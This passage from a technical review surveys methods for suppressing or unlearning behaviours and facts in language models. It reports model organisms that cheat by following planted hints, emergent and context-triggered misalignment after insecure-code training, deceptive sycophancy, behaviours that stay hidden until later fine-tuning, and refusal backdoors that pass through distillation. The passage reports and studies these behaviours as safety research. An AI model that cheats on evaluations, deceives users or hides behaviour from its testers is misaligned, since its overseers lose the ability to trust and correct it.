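| Three planted, one wrong in another way | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

When the other answers in a group cheat, a random wrong answer gets exactly the same reinforcement as a correct one. He and colleagues noticed this risk when designing their own method, which discards such answers, but they kept them in plain GRPO. The scoring could therefore explain part of the gap between the two methods on Qwen3-4B.

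### Practice at recovering from a bad start

Prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning (PEARL) is meant to fix a weakness that remains even when GRPO works. Once a model has mostly stopped cheating, nearly all its rollouts are good from the first word, so training rarely teaches it to recover after it has begun to cheat. Further training that leads it to start a response badly could then bring back the rest of the behaviour.

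PEARL first collects cheating answers from the organism, sampling 50 per question and keeping those that end with the planted option. During reinforcement learning, the model writes four answers to each question from the beginning and four continuations from each of two bad starts. Each bad start is a stored cheating answer cut at a random point within its first 256 tokens. PEARL calculates advantages separately for each starting point and trains only on the text the model writes from there.

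PEARL had the highest accuracy among the suppression methods on both models, with and without hints. The next table shows how GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate changed after retraining on either the original cheating data or 6,000 ordinary mathematics and coding examples.

| Method | After suppression | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
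| Supervised, bad starts | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

After 2,000 cheating examples, the PEARL model still followed fewer hints than the original model had. The method in the second row uses the same kind of bad starts but trains the model to copy a fixed correction and a reference answer. It was no more durable than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so bad starts alone don't explain PEARL's advantage.

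Some of PEARL's advantage over GRPO may come from extra computation, since PEARL uses up to three times as many rollouts as GRPO. When GRPO used eight rollouts per question instead of four, its exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples was over 20%, much closer to PEARL's.

In one setting, the effect of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer than that of PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, both methods had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the supervised model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He and colleagues attribute this to the supervised data, which showed the model exactly how to respond to each kind of hint. Nobody can write such data for a behaviour that has no recognisable trigger.

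Ordinary retraining on general reasoning examples without hints removed most of the cheating from the Qwen3-4B model that GRPO had failed to fix. Its exploit rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%, close to the PEARL model's 4.0% after the same training, and its accuracy without hints doubled to 50.8%. For this model, a low exploit rate after ordinary retraining is therefore weak evidence that an earlier method durably suppressed cheating, because the retraining itself reduces cheating.

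### Harmful advice after training on insecure code

The insecure-code model gives misaligned answers to many kinds of questions, so the researchers treated it with general safety data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 500 questions with safe and helpful answers, and alignment scores from GPT-4o-mini served as the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers tested two versions of gradient ascent, one on the insecure code and one on the model's own misaligned answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers after suppression and after retraining on insecure code.

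| | After suppression | 2,000 insecure examples | 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Gradient ascent on the code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Gradient ascent on its own answers | 32.1% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Supervised | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| GRPO after warm-up | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after warm-up | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Gradient ascent on the code worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning, both immediately and after retraining. This is one of the better results for ascent in these experiments. The behaviour may have been easier to undo because the model had learned it recently and ascent used the data that had caused it. A developer who finds bad behaviour in a finished model often won't know which data caused it.

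Ascent on the model's own misaligned answers did not lower the rate, which rose from 29.5% to 32.1%, and the average alignment score fell from 66 to 52. The squeezing effect could explain this if the most likely alternative to one harmful answer was another harmful answer, but the experiment did not measure which answers gained probability. Retraining on 2,000 insecure examples then lowered the rate to 12.7%, which suggests that ascent had partly broken the model and that any coherent training text helped repair it.

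The first row is the control for the relearning test. The original model had never been trained on the insecure code, and it learned to misbehave faster than most of the treated models relearned to. By this test, the treatments did more than mask the behaviour. PEARL made the model far more resistant to insecure code than a model with no history of misbehaviour, so it must have added protection as well as removing the behaviour.

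The size of PEARL's advantage depends on the comparison. A warm-up helped GRPO on Qwen3-4B but hurt it here. Without one, GRPO's misalignment rate was 0.25%, compared with 0.13% for PEARL. When GRPO used the same 24 rollouts per question as PEARL, the rates after 18,000 insecure examples were 1.5% for GRPO and 0.12% for PEARL, or about 12 misaligned answers in 800 compared with one. Three other judge models also gave the PEARL model the lowest misalignment rates, so it had not simply learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates well.

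All of these rates come from ordinary questions, which can miss misbehaviour that depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. They then asked it the same eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data. Almost none of its answers to the plain questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned with the Python instruction. For GPT-4.1, the rate with the instruction was 31.2%.

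Training on harmless examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. With 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the Python instruction was only 0.41%, though that was about ten times the rate on plain questions. He and colleagues used no such cue, so their results don't show how much of the misbehaviour was masked in this way.

The style of the training data can also distort results. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was made misaligned with risky financial advice and then trained on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when the researchers tried to misalign the model again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the lengths matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become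 misaligned again. The safe answers in the PEARL experiments averaged about 300 words and followed a consistent structure, so length or style might account for some of the suppression there too.

Intervening in a model's activations during training has even increased the behavior it was meant to suppress. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from a direction associated with a misaligned character. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, while steering in a random direction lowered it. Training may have adjusted the weights to compensate for the steering, which was then absent during testing. The result comes from one run per condition, and removing a similar direction during a lighter form of fine-tuning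 reduced misalignment.

### Unlearning refusals in one domain

Most chatbots should be cautious about medical advice, but a medical chatbot has to give it. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a developer could make a model unlearn refusals in a single domain. They were trying to remove these refusals, whereas the preference training described earlier had removed refusals by accident.

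They used NPO on two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The forget set was each model's own refusals of either cybersecurity requests (620 for Mistral and 700 for Qwen) or requests about physical safety (637 prompts). They then measured refusals in seven domains. For bias and toxicity, an answer counted as a refusal if a judge model found nothing biased or toxic in it. These are the refusal rates for Mistral-7B.

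| Domain | Before | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| Physical safety | 94.0% | 64.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 39.6% | 16.7% | 26.0% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
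| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Most of the unintended damage from unlearning cybersecurity refusals was to physical safety. The effects of unlearning safety refusals spread much further, lowering cybersecurity refusals by 57 points, as much as safety refusals. Qwen behaved similarly. Safety refusals fell from 98.0% to 18.3%, cybersecurity refusals from 93.0% to 13.0%, and the rate of unbiased answers from 100% to 62.0%.

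The spread did not show up in general exam scores. Mistral's MMLU score fell by only about one point, partly because the researchers chose checkpoints where such scores had barely changed. Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they mostly measured a loss of caution, which is narrower than the hostile or dangerous advice that training on insecure code produced.

The effect may spread partly because refusals in different domains begin with much the same words, so making those words less likely in one domain makes them less likely in others. But that can't be the whole explanation, because unlearning cybersecurity refusals had almost no effect on refusals about bias. The researchers also compared the models' activations before unlearning. In Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activations on safety prompts, while the direction for safety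 overlapped with every domain. This matches the pattern of damage, but with only two targets, it is weak evidence that overlap can predict which domains will be damaged.

To limit the damage, the researchers added an ordinary loss on retain data, which consisted of refusals from the other domains and harmless requests. This fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of what it had lost on bias. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals rose from 13.0% to 55.0%, still far below the original 93.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on compliant answers, with the same kind of retain data, restored more, bringing Mistral's score on bias back to 96.0%. NPO specifies only what to avoid, which may make its side effects harder to contain. Neither test shows what happens in domains that the developer forgets to include in the retain data.

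Unlearning at first failed to remove Qwen's safety refusals. When the researchers trained only small added matrices, the model kept refusing, but in computer code instead of sentences. In one case it wrote a Python function that returned "False". The training had made the listed refusals less likely, but the model could still refuse in other ways, just as a model can still produce a paraphrase of a fact it was trained to forget. The model complied only after the researchers trained all its weights.

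### Success for a behaviour and for a fact

For the cheating organism, the closest equivalent to a retrained reference model is the original GPT-OSS-20B, which followed 26.1% of the hints. The organism followed only 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.0% after PEARL. In data deletion, falling this far below the reference would count as over-unlearning, but a developer who wants an honest model has no reason to preserve the original model's tendency to follow hints.

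If a model relearns a fact from text that doesn't mention it, the fact must still have been in the weights. Cheating by following a hint doesn't require a stored fact, because the prompt contains the answer, so any capable model can learn to do it. The return of cheating after 2,000 examples is therefore hard to interpret without a control, which He and colleagues report for the insecure-code model but not for the cheating model.

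Unlearning a behaviour, unlike unlearning a fact, often depends on the model keeping what it knows. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied models that answer a question correctly when asked neutrally, but endorse a user's mistaken answer when told to please the user. Unlearning should remove the link between the instruction and the false answer while preserving the true answer. Most of their test questions were of this kind, and the rest involved pressure to misstate a fact.

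Applying NPO to the deceptive answers of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models reduced deception from 50.4% to 25.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and from 66.6% to 2.5% in QwQ. In a sample of 25 QwQ replies that a text-matching program still flagged as deceptive, 20 kept the flattering tone but dropped the false claim. Another method, SSPU, which disrupts activations as RMU does, made QwQ deceptive more often, raising the share of flagged answers from 72.0% to 87.1%.

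Even successful suppression can remove desirable behaviour that resembles the target. After NPO, QwQ kept 18 of the 30 secrets it was asked to keep, down from 27. It also agreed with users who suggested the right answer 72.2% of the time, down from 91.5%. Every hint in the cheating experiments pointed to a wrong option, so those results don't show whether the treated models would also ignore a correct hint.

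A behaviour can also be absent from every test and still emerge after further fine-tuning. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The models showed no sign of discouraging friendships afterwards. But when the researchers fine-tuned them only to explain science in Ducky's style, the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Two other invented characters produced similar results, and the behaviour left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23 to 93% of answers across the experiments. Unlearning the hidden behaviour could prevent this, but only if the developer already knew what to look for.

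## Training in a replacement answer

A replacement objective trains the model to give a different answer, such as a vague reply, a refusal or a false fact, whereas gradient ascent and NPO only train it not to give the old one. Some methods, such as FASD, combine the two approaches. Others use only ordinary training on the replacement and never directly lower the old answer's probability. This removes a major cause of collapse but may leave the old answer in the weights.

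### A loss that stops at zero

Let $\tilde a$ be the replacement answer to a question $q$. Ordinary training towards $\tilde a$ lowers $-\log p_w(\tilde a \mid q)$, which, unlike the ascent loss, cannot fall below zero. The objective needs no separate term against the old answer, because once the replacement has a probability of 0.99, at most 0.01 is left for all other answers, including the old one.

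In the softmax model used earlier for gradient ascent, training towards one option lowers the score of every other option in proportion to that option's probability. The score of the most likely of these other options therefore falls fastest, whereas under gradient ascent it rose most. The table shows this for four options with a step size of 1.

| | Old answer | Option 2 | Option 3 | Replacement |
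|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| After four steps | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

In this example, the old answer loses most of its lead over options 2 and 3 but never falls behind them, because its score falls faster than theirs only while it is more probable than they are. If the replacement is ruled out, the old answer is still the most probable one left. Answers in a real model share weights, so only experiments can show how much of the lead remains.

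### Vague answers and the probability seesaw

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, train models to give deliberately vague answers. Asked how fans can contact an invented person, the model should mention electronic communication in general, not an email address. Another language model prepares the data. It rewords each forget question in several ways, writes vague answers, and checks that they introduce no new private details. The loss is

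$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde F \cup G}[-\log p_w] + \mathbb{E}_{R}[-\log p_w] + \mathbb{E}_{R}[D_{\text{KL}}(p_w \,\Vert\, p_{w_0})],$$

where $\tilde F$ is the rewritten forget set, $G$ is general text, $R$ is the retain set and $w_0$ are the original weights. No term can fall below zero.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on KnowUnDo, a set of questions about invented private details, and on the 20-author TOFU task. An answer counts as forgotten if it contains few of the reference answer's key names or contradicts the reference. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers to forget questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

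| | KnowUnDo: forgotten | Retained | Fluency | TOFU: forgotten | Retained | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 98% | 4.9 | 3% | 94% | 4.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 100% | 6% | 1.0 | 100% | 22% | 1.0 |
| NPO, retain loss | 99% | 45% | 1.1 | 100% | 54% | 1.3 |
| ReLearn | 88% | 74% | 4.9 | 81% | 98% | 4.8 |

Gibberish counts as forgetting, so the near-perfect forgetting scores of gradient ascent and NPO largely reflect collapse. NPO did worse here than in earlier tests on the same TOFU task, where it kept most of the model's utility, so the unlearning in these runs may have been too aggressive. ReLearn kept the model fluent, but the model still revealed 12 to 19% of the answers.

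Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a "probability seesaw", which they observed in the five most likely next tokens. Ascent and NPO first push down the top token, and a runner-up that may also be sensitive takes its place, much as the squeezing effect predicts. With more training, the runner-up falls too, and the probability ends up scattered over random tokens. The loss on a single example doesn't push down a runner-up that is absent from the forget text, so this second stage probably comes from shared weights or from other forget examples.

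In one example, the original model's later layers favoured part of a private address before the model wrote it, while the same layers in the model trained with ReLearn favoured related words such as "located". ReLearn's forgetting score held up under a jailbreak prompt and a change in the numerical precision of the weights, which lowered NPO's score by 9.1% and 18.2%. These checks do not show whether retraining would bring the details back.

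### Training on the model's own answers

Model collapse usually means the loss of variety in a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause it deliberately, but only on forget questions. In their method, partial model collapse, the model writes several answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to each question. Training then makes the answer least like the model's original one, $a_{\text{orig}}$, more likely, and the cycle repeats:

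$$L = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[\log p_w(a \mid q)] - \mathbb{E}_{q \in F}[\log p_w(\hat a \mid q)], \qquad \hat a = \arg\max_{a_i}\,\big(1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(a_i, a_{\text{orig}})\big).$$

The developer needs the forget questions but not their true answers.

If a model gives its old answer 90% of the time and writes ten answers per round, the chance that at least one differs is 65%. If training reproduced the selected answers perfectly, the model would give a different answer 65% of the time after one round and 99.997% after two. Scholten and colleagues prove that the process converges to the highest reward under similarly ideal conditions, as long as the starting model has some chance of giving an answer with that reward. Real training is slower, and with ten samples per question, the small model Phi-1.5 collapsed only in the eighth epoch.

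The reward doesn't specify what the new answer should be, and the models ended up giving invented facts, gibberish or generic refusals. Llama-3.2-3B typically returned an empty reply, which gets the maximum reward because it shares no words with the old answer. General utility dropped sharply at collapse and then quickly recovered.

Scholten and colleagues tried 100 settings per method on the 20-author TOFU task, and partial model collapse gave the best trade-off between forgetting and utility on all three models. This comparison favours their method, because ROUGE-L is both its reward and the measure of forgetting. In a stricter test, they sampled 100 answers to each question and took the most revealing one, with and without a fixed neutral opening to the reply. A model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" leaked much more with the opening, while one trained with partial model collapse leaked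 little either way.

In the experiments, NPO also had side effects that the new method avoided. It lowered the probability of words from the forget set in ordinary Wikipedia text by 0.12 on average, compared with a model trained only on the retain set. On 84 multiple-choice questions, when NPO had made one option very improbable, that option was often the correct one. This pattern is more direct evidence of inversion in a text model than the below-chance accuracy scores described earlier. Scholten and colleagues leave relearning to future work.

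### Memorising first, then reversing

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, avoid ascent without supplying a replacement answer. They first train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set more strongly, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. They then move the original weights $w_0$ away from the memorising copy's weights $w_{\text{mem}}$:

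$$L_{\text{mem}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}[-\log p_w] + \mathbb{E}_{R}[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{w_0} \,\Vert\, p_w)], \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w_0 + \alpha\,(w_0 - w_{\text{mem}}).$$

If memorising raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, setting $\alpha = 4$ subtracts four times that change from the original weight, giving 0.38. This should reverse the effect of memorising as long as the model responds roughly linearly to small changes in its weights. The training loss has a lower limit and the developer chooses the size of the reversal, so the process can't diverge as gradient ascent does. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the MUSE news articles.

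| | Verbatim recall, forgotten | Knowledge, forgotten | Knowledge, retained | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 | −58.8% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0% |
| $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8% |
| $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8% |

With $\alpha = 4$, the default, the model keeps almost all the knowledge it is meant to retain, whereas gradient ascent reduces the score for that knowledge to zero. But it scores far lower on questions about the forgotten articles than the retrained model, which can still answer some of them. With $\alpha = 1$, it scores about the same as the retrained model on those questions, but still shows too many signs of having been trained on the articles. On TOFU, forget quality was 0.06 at $\alpha = 4$, just above the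 usual threshold of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for both gradient ascent and NPO.

Huang and colleagues also found that their method moves the weights in a similar direction to NPO and almost exactly opposite to memorising. Relearning the forget set would push the weights back along roughly the same line, so this method could be especially easy to undo, though we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether it is.

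### The obfuscation objection

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* argues that training in false answers adds knowledge without removing any. It represents a model's knowledge as a graph in which, for example, a "born in" link connects a person to a town. False training text adds links to other towns and leaves the original in place. The model then has several candidate towns, so it should be less uncertain than a model that never learned the fact. A question that rules out the false towns could recover the true one.

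The paper tests this on WHP+, a method that trains the model on passages about other people, with their names replaced by the target's. The multiple-choice questions had five options, including the true answer and a false one from the training passages. Higher entropy again means a more even spread of probability.

| | Accuracy, forgotten people | Entropy | Accuracy, other facts from the same articles |
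|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 0.18 | 76.7% |
| WHP+ | 36.7% | 1.10 | 73.1% |
| DF-MCQ | 18.9% | 1.61 | 63.2% |
| Guessing | 20% | 1.61 | – |

WHP+ left accuracy well above chance. For one of the five pairs of people, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, which looks like entrenchment, though the result is based on only a few dozen questions.

The paper's alternative, DF-MCQ, trains the model to give every option the same probability:

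$$L = \sum_{\text{forget}} D_{\text{KL}}(p_w \,\Vert\, u) + \sum_{\text{retain}} D_{\text{KL}}(p_w \,\Vert\, p_{w_0}),$$

where $u$ is the flat distribution over the option letters. Like the loss for a fixed answer, this one can't fall below zero. Nobody has to mark the correct options, and one person takes 300 to 400 automatically generated questions. The model then refused 92.7% of open questions about the forgotten people, compared with 9.2% for WHP+, although the loss never mentions refusing. The researchers had, however, adjusted the learning rate until the model refused.

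The flat distribution is weaker evidence of removal than it appears, because the method trains the model directly on questions of this type. When forced to answer yes or no, the DF-MCQ model answered "Yes" to 78% of true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. The gap could mean that some knowledge remains, but the test included only 23 true statements. The paper acknowledges that no sharp boundary separates obfuscation from unlearning, and that enough false answers would in principle remove the fact.

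### Overwriting birthdays and addresses

The evidence for ReLearn, partial model collapse, memorise-then-reverse and DF-MCQ shows that they change a model's outputs. Whiteout, a method for hiding personal details, has also been tested for relearning. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) choose one false value for a person's birthday, email or home address. The model itself writes about ten varied sentences stating that value, and is then trained on them with ordinary fine-tuning.

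After Whiteout training, seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, never gave the true value in reply to direct or indirect questions. Ten training sentences were enough to hide even facts that the researchers had taught Llama 3.2 with 1,000 examples, though facts taught with 10,000 examples needed 100 sentences. Gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training hid the facts just as completely but did more damage. Llama 3.2 scored 79% on an easy science exam before training, 78% after Whiteout, 75% after gradient ascent, 29% after NPO and 66% after refusal training. However, the last three methods had no retain set, and the researchers had tuned them to prioritize hiding the facts.

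For the relearning test, Ha and colleagues assumed that an attacker knew four of five protected facts. They retrained three models until each answered all four correctly, and the fifth fact never returned. They argue that relearning works when its gradient roughly reverses the gradient that caused the forgetting. Overwriting pushes the model towards a new value, so learning other people's true values doesn't reverse that push.

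The result supports Whiteout, especially since Yoon and colleagues found that retraining on sentences of the same form best restores a forgotten answer. But four facts are very little training data, and the researchers had added many of the protected details to the models by fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger recovered less than 35% of birthdays taught by fine-tuning, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on random wrong answers. So a method could do fairly well on such facts without being robust in general.

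Two further tests address the obfuscation objection more directly. When Ha and colleagues repeatedly told the models that their answers were wrong and asked for others, the models never gave the true value. A membership test, which checks for signs that a model was trained on a statement, detected the false values but no longer detected the true ones. The old answer therefore seems to have lost the lead it kept in the four-option example.

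Whiteout still doesn't meet the standard for data deletion, because a retrained reference model would not confidently state a false birthday. The same technique can also plant falsehoods. Five sentences were enough to make two of the models say that the White House is in Salt Lake City.

### Bringing back an overwritten fact

Unlearning false facts can restore a model's correct answers, which suggests that overwriting had not destroyed the true facts. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on 3,000 passages containing false versions of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, then applied unlearning to the passages without showing the model any correct ones. In one typical setting, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 45.7% after the false training. Unlearning with NPO raised it to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%. The next table covers only questions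 that the model answered correctly before the false training and wrongly after it.

| Unlearning method | True answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence from the corrupted model | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Most of the true facts had therefore remained in the model, hidden by the false ones. Gradient ascent removed the false answers almost as often as NPO did, but it moved their probability to other wrong answers.

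Ha and colleagues also tried to undo Whiteout's overwriting, but only with gradient ascent, the method that restored the least in *RESTOR*. Their models then produced gibberish when asked for the private facts, so the attempt was inconclusive.

The overwriting in *RESTOR* may have been shallower, though. Rezaei and colleagues found that accuracy also dropped for people whom the false passages never mentioned, so the model had partly learned to answer certain kinds of question wrongly. That could be easier to undo than changes to facts about one person. Recovery was also best for properties on which the model was accurate from the start, such as citizenship, and poor for others, such as causes of death.

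No method reversed a more thorough corruption, in which the researchers inserted the names of five famous people into unrelated encyclopedia passages. This cut accuracy on those people from 67.3% to 30.9%, and accuracy stayed between 28 and 33% after gradient ascent, the KL method or NPO. The varied contexts may have destroyed the facts or only made them unrecoverable by these three methods. Retraining the model on some of the true facts and testing whether the others return could help to tell which.

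## Filtering data, isolating weights and distilling a new network

The methods described so far all edit weights that already encode the target, so some of it can survive the edit. Three other methods try to keep the target out of the final weights. Filtering removes the relevant text before training starts. Gradient routing confines the target to a small group of weights during training, which the developer then deletes. Distillation trains a new network to imitate an unlearned one.

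### Why matching outputs is not enough

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce another network's probabilities for every next token. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to test what happens when an unlearned model's outputs are almost perfect. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text and chose Korean as the target to unlearn. For the retrained reference model, they used only the English text. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages until almost no difference remained.

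Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had now unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the reference model learned it. A randomly initialised network trained to copy the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. A second experiment, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

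The two students differed only in their starting weights. The bilingual model could match the reference model's outputs by changing just enough to hide its Korean ability, leaving most of the weights that process the language in place. The new network had no such weights, and because the reference model had no Korean ability, it could match those outputs without learning Korean.

Developers normally have no retrained reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary unlearned models as teachers, made with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model towards flat predictions on the target. In every case, a new student relearned the target more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the flat-prediction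 teacher scored 80% on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. The RMU teacher scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

A collapsed model is an even worse teacher. *DUET* (2026) distilled from a model that gradient ascent had damaged, and the student forgot the target poorly and lost much of its general knowledge. Copying only the teacher's predictions on the forget set worked better, but not as well as distilling from an intact model with instructions in its prompt.

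### Adding noise before distilling

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. If $w_{\text{unl}}$ are the unlearned weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, the student starts from

$$w_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

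The student is an exact copy of the unlearned model when $\alpha = 0$ and a new network when $\alpha = \beta = 1$. If a weight is 0.50 and the noise drawn for it is 0.20, then setting $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ changes the weight to $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.20 = 0.212$. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers found that $\alpha$ mattered far more than $\beta$. Distillation continued until the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or had seen the training data once.

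More damage made the target harder to relearn, but repairing the student then took more compute. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped. For multiplication and division, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of that model's compute. This figure excludes the compute used to train the original model. UNDO needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

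Hazardous biology is harder to separate from what a model has to keep than Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, the researchers applied a milder version of the method ($\alpha = 0.25$, with no noise) to Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning under seven different attacks, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer repair restores the lost accuracy.

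A student may also acquire a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with that trait. This is called subliminal learning. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses handwritten digits to examine a theory that predicts it when the student's weights start close to the teacher's, as those of a lightly damaged copy do. A new network may also acquire such traits, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that subliminal learning does not require teacher and student to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

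How much passes from teacher to student also depends on what the student is trained on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied backdoors that control when a model refuses, and found that they passed weakly through text the teacher had written but much more strongly through its raw token scores. UNDO trains the student on the teacher's full probabilities, which carry nearly the same information as those scores. The relearning tests show that little Korean or arithmetic got through, but they can't rule out the transfer of traits that nobody tested for.

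### Leaving the text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. They used a language model to compile a blocklist of terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The first stage of their filter keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which is over 90% of documents. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the compute used for training.

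The stricter of their two filters skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8.4% of the main training set. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology with either filter. On direct questions and prompt attacks, the filtered models did about as well as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations on hazardous text much as RMU does.

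Filtering withstood further training better than earlier defences. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats. Earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models unchanged.

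The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text would be a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. The models also had modest abilities, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the biosecurity questions. A stronger model might learn the missing material faster.

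Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A search tool could supply a model with hazardous text in the same way. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

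O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology, similar to the replacement answers described earlier, to the filtered training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models guess multiple-choice answers.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents is crude, because a useful document can contain a few unwanted sentences, and even a few sentences can teach a model a lot. Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that GPT-2 learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore trained a classifier to flag individual unwanted tokens. The model either gets no training signal from the flagged tokens or sees a placeholder in their place.

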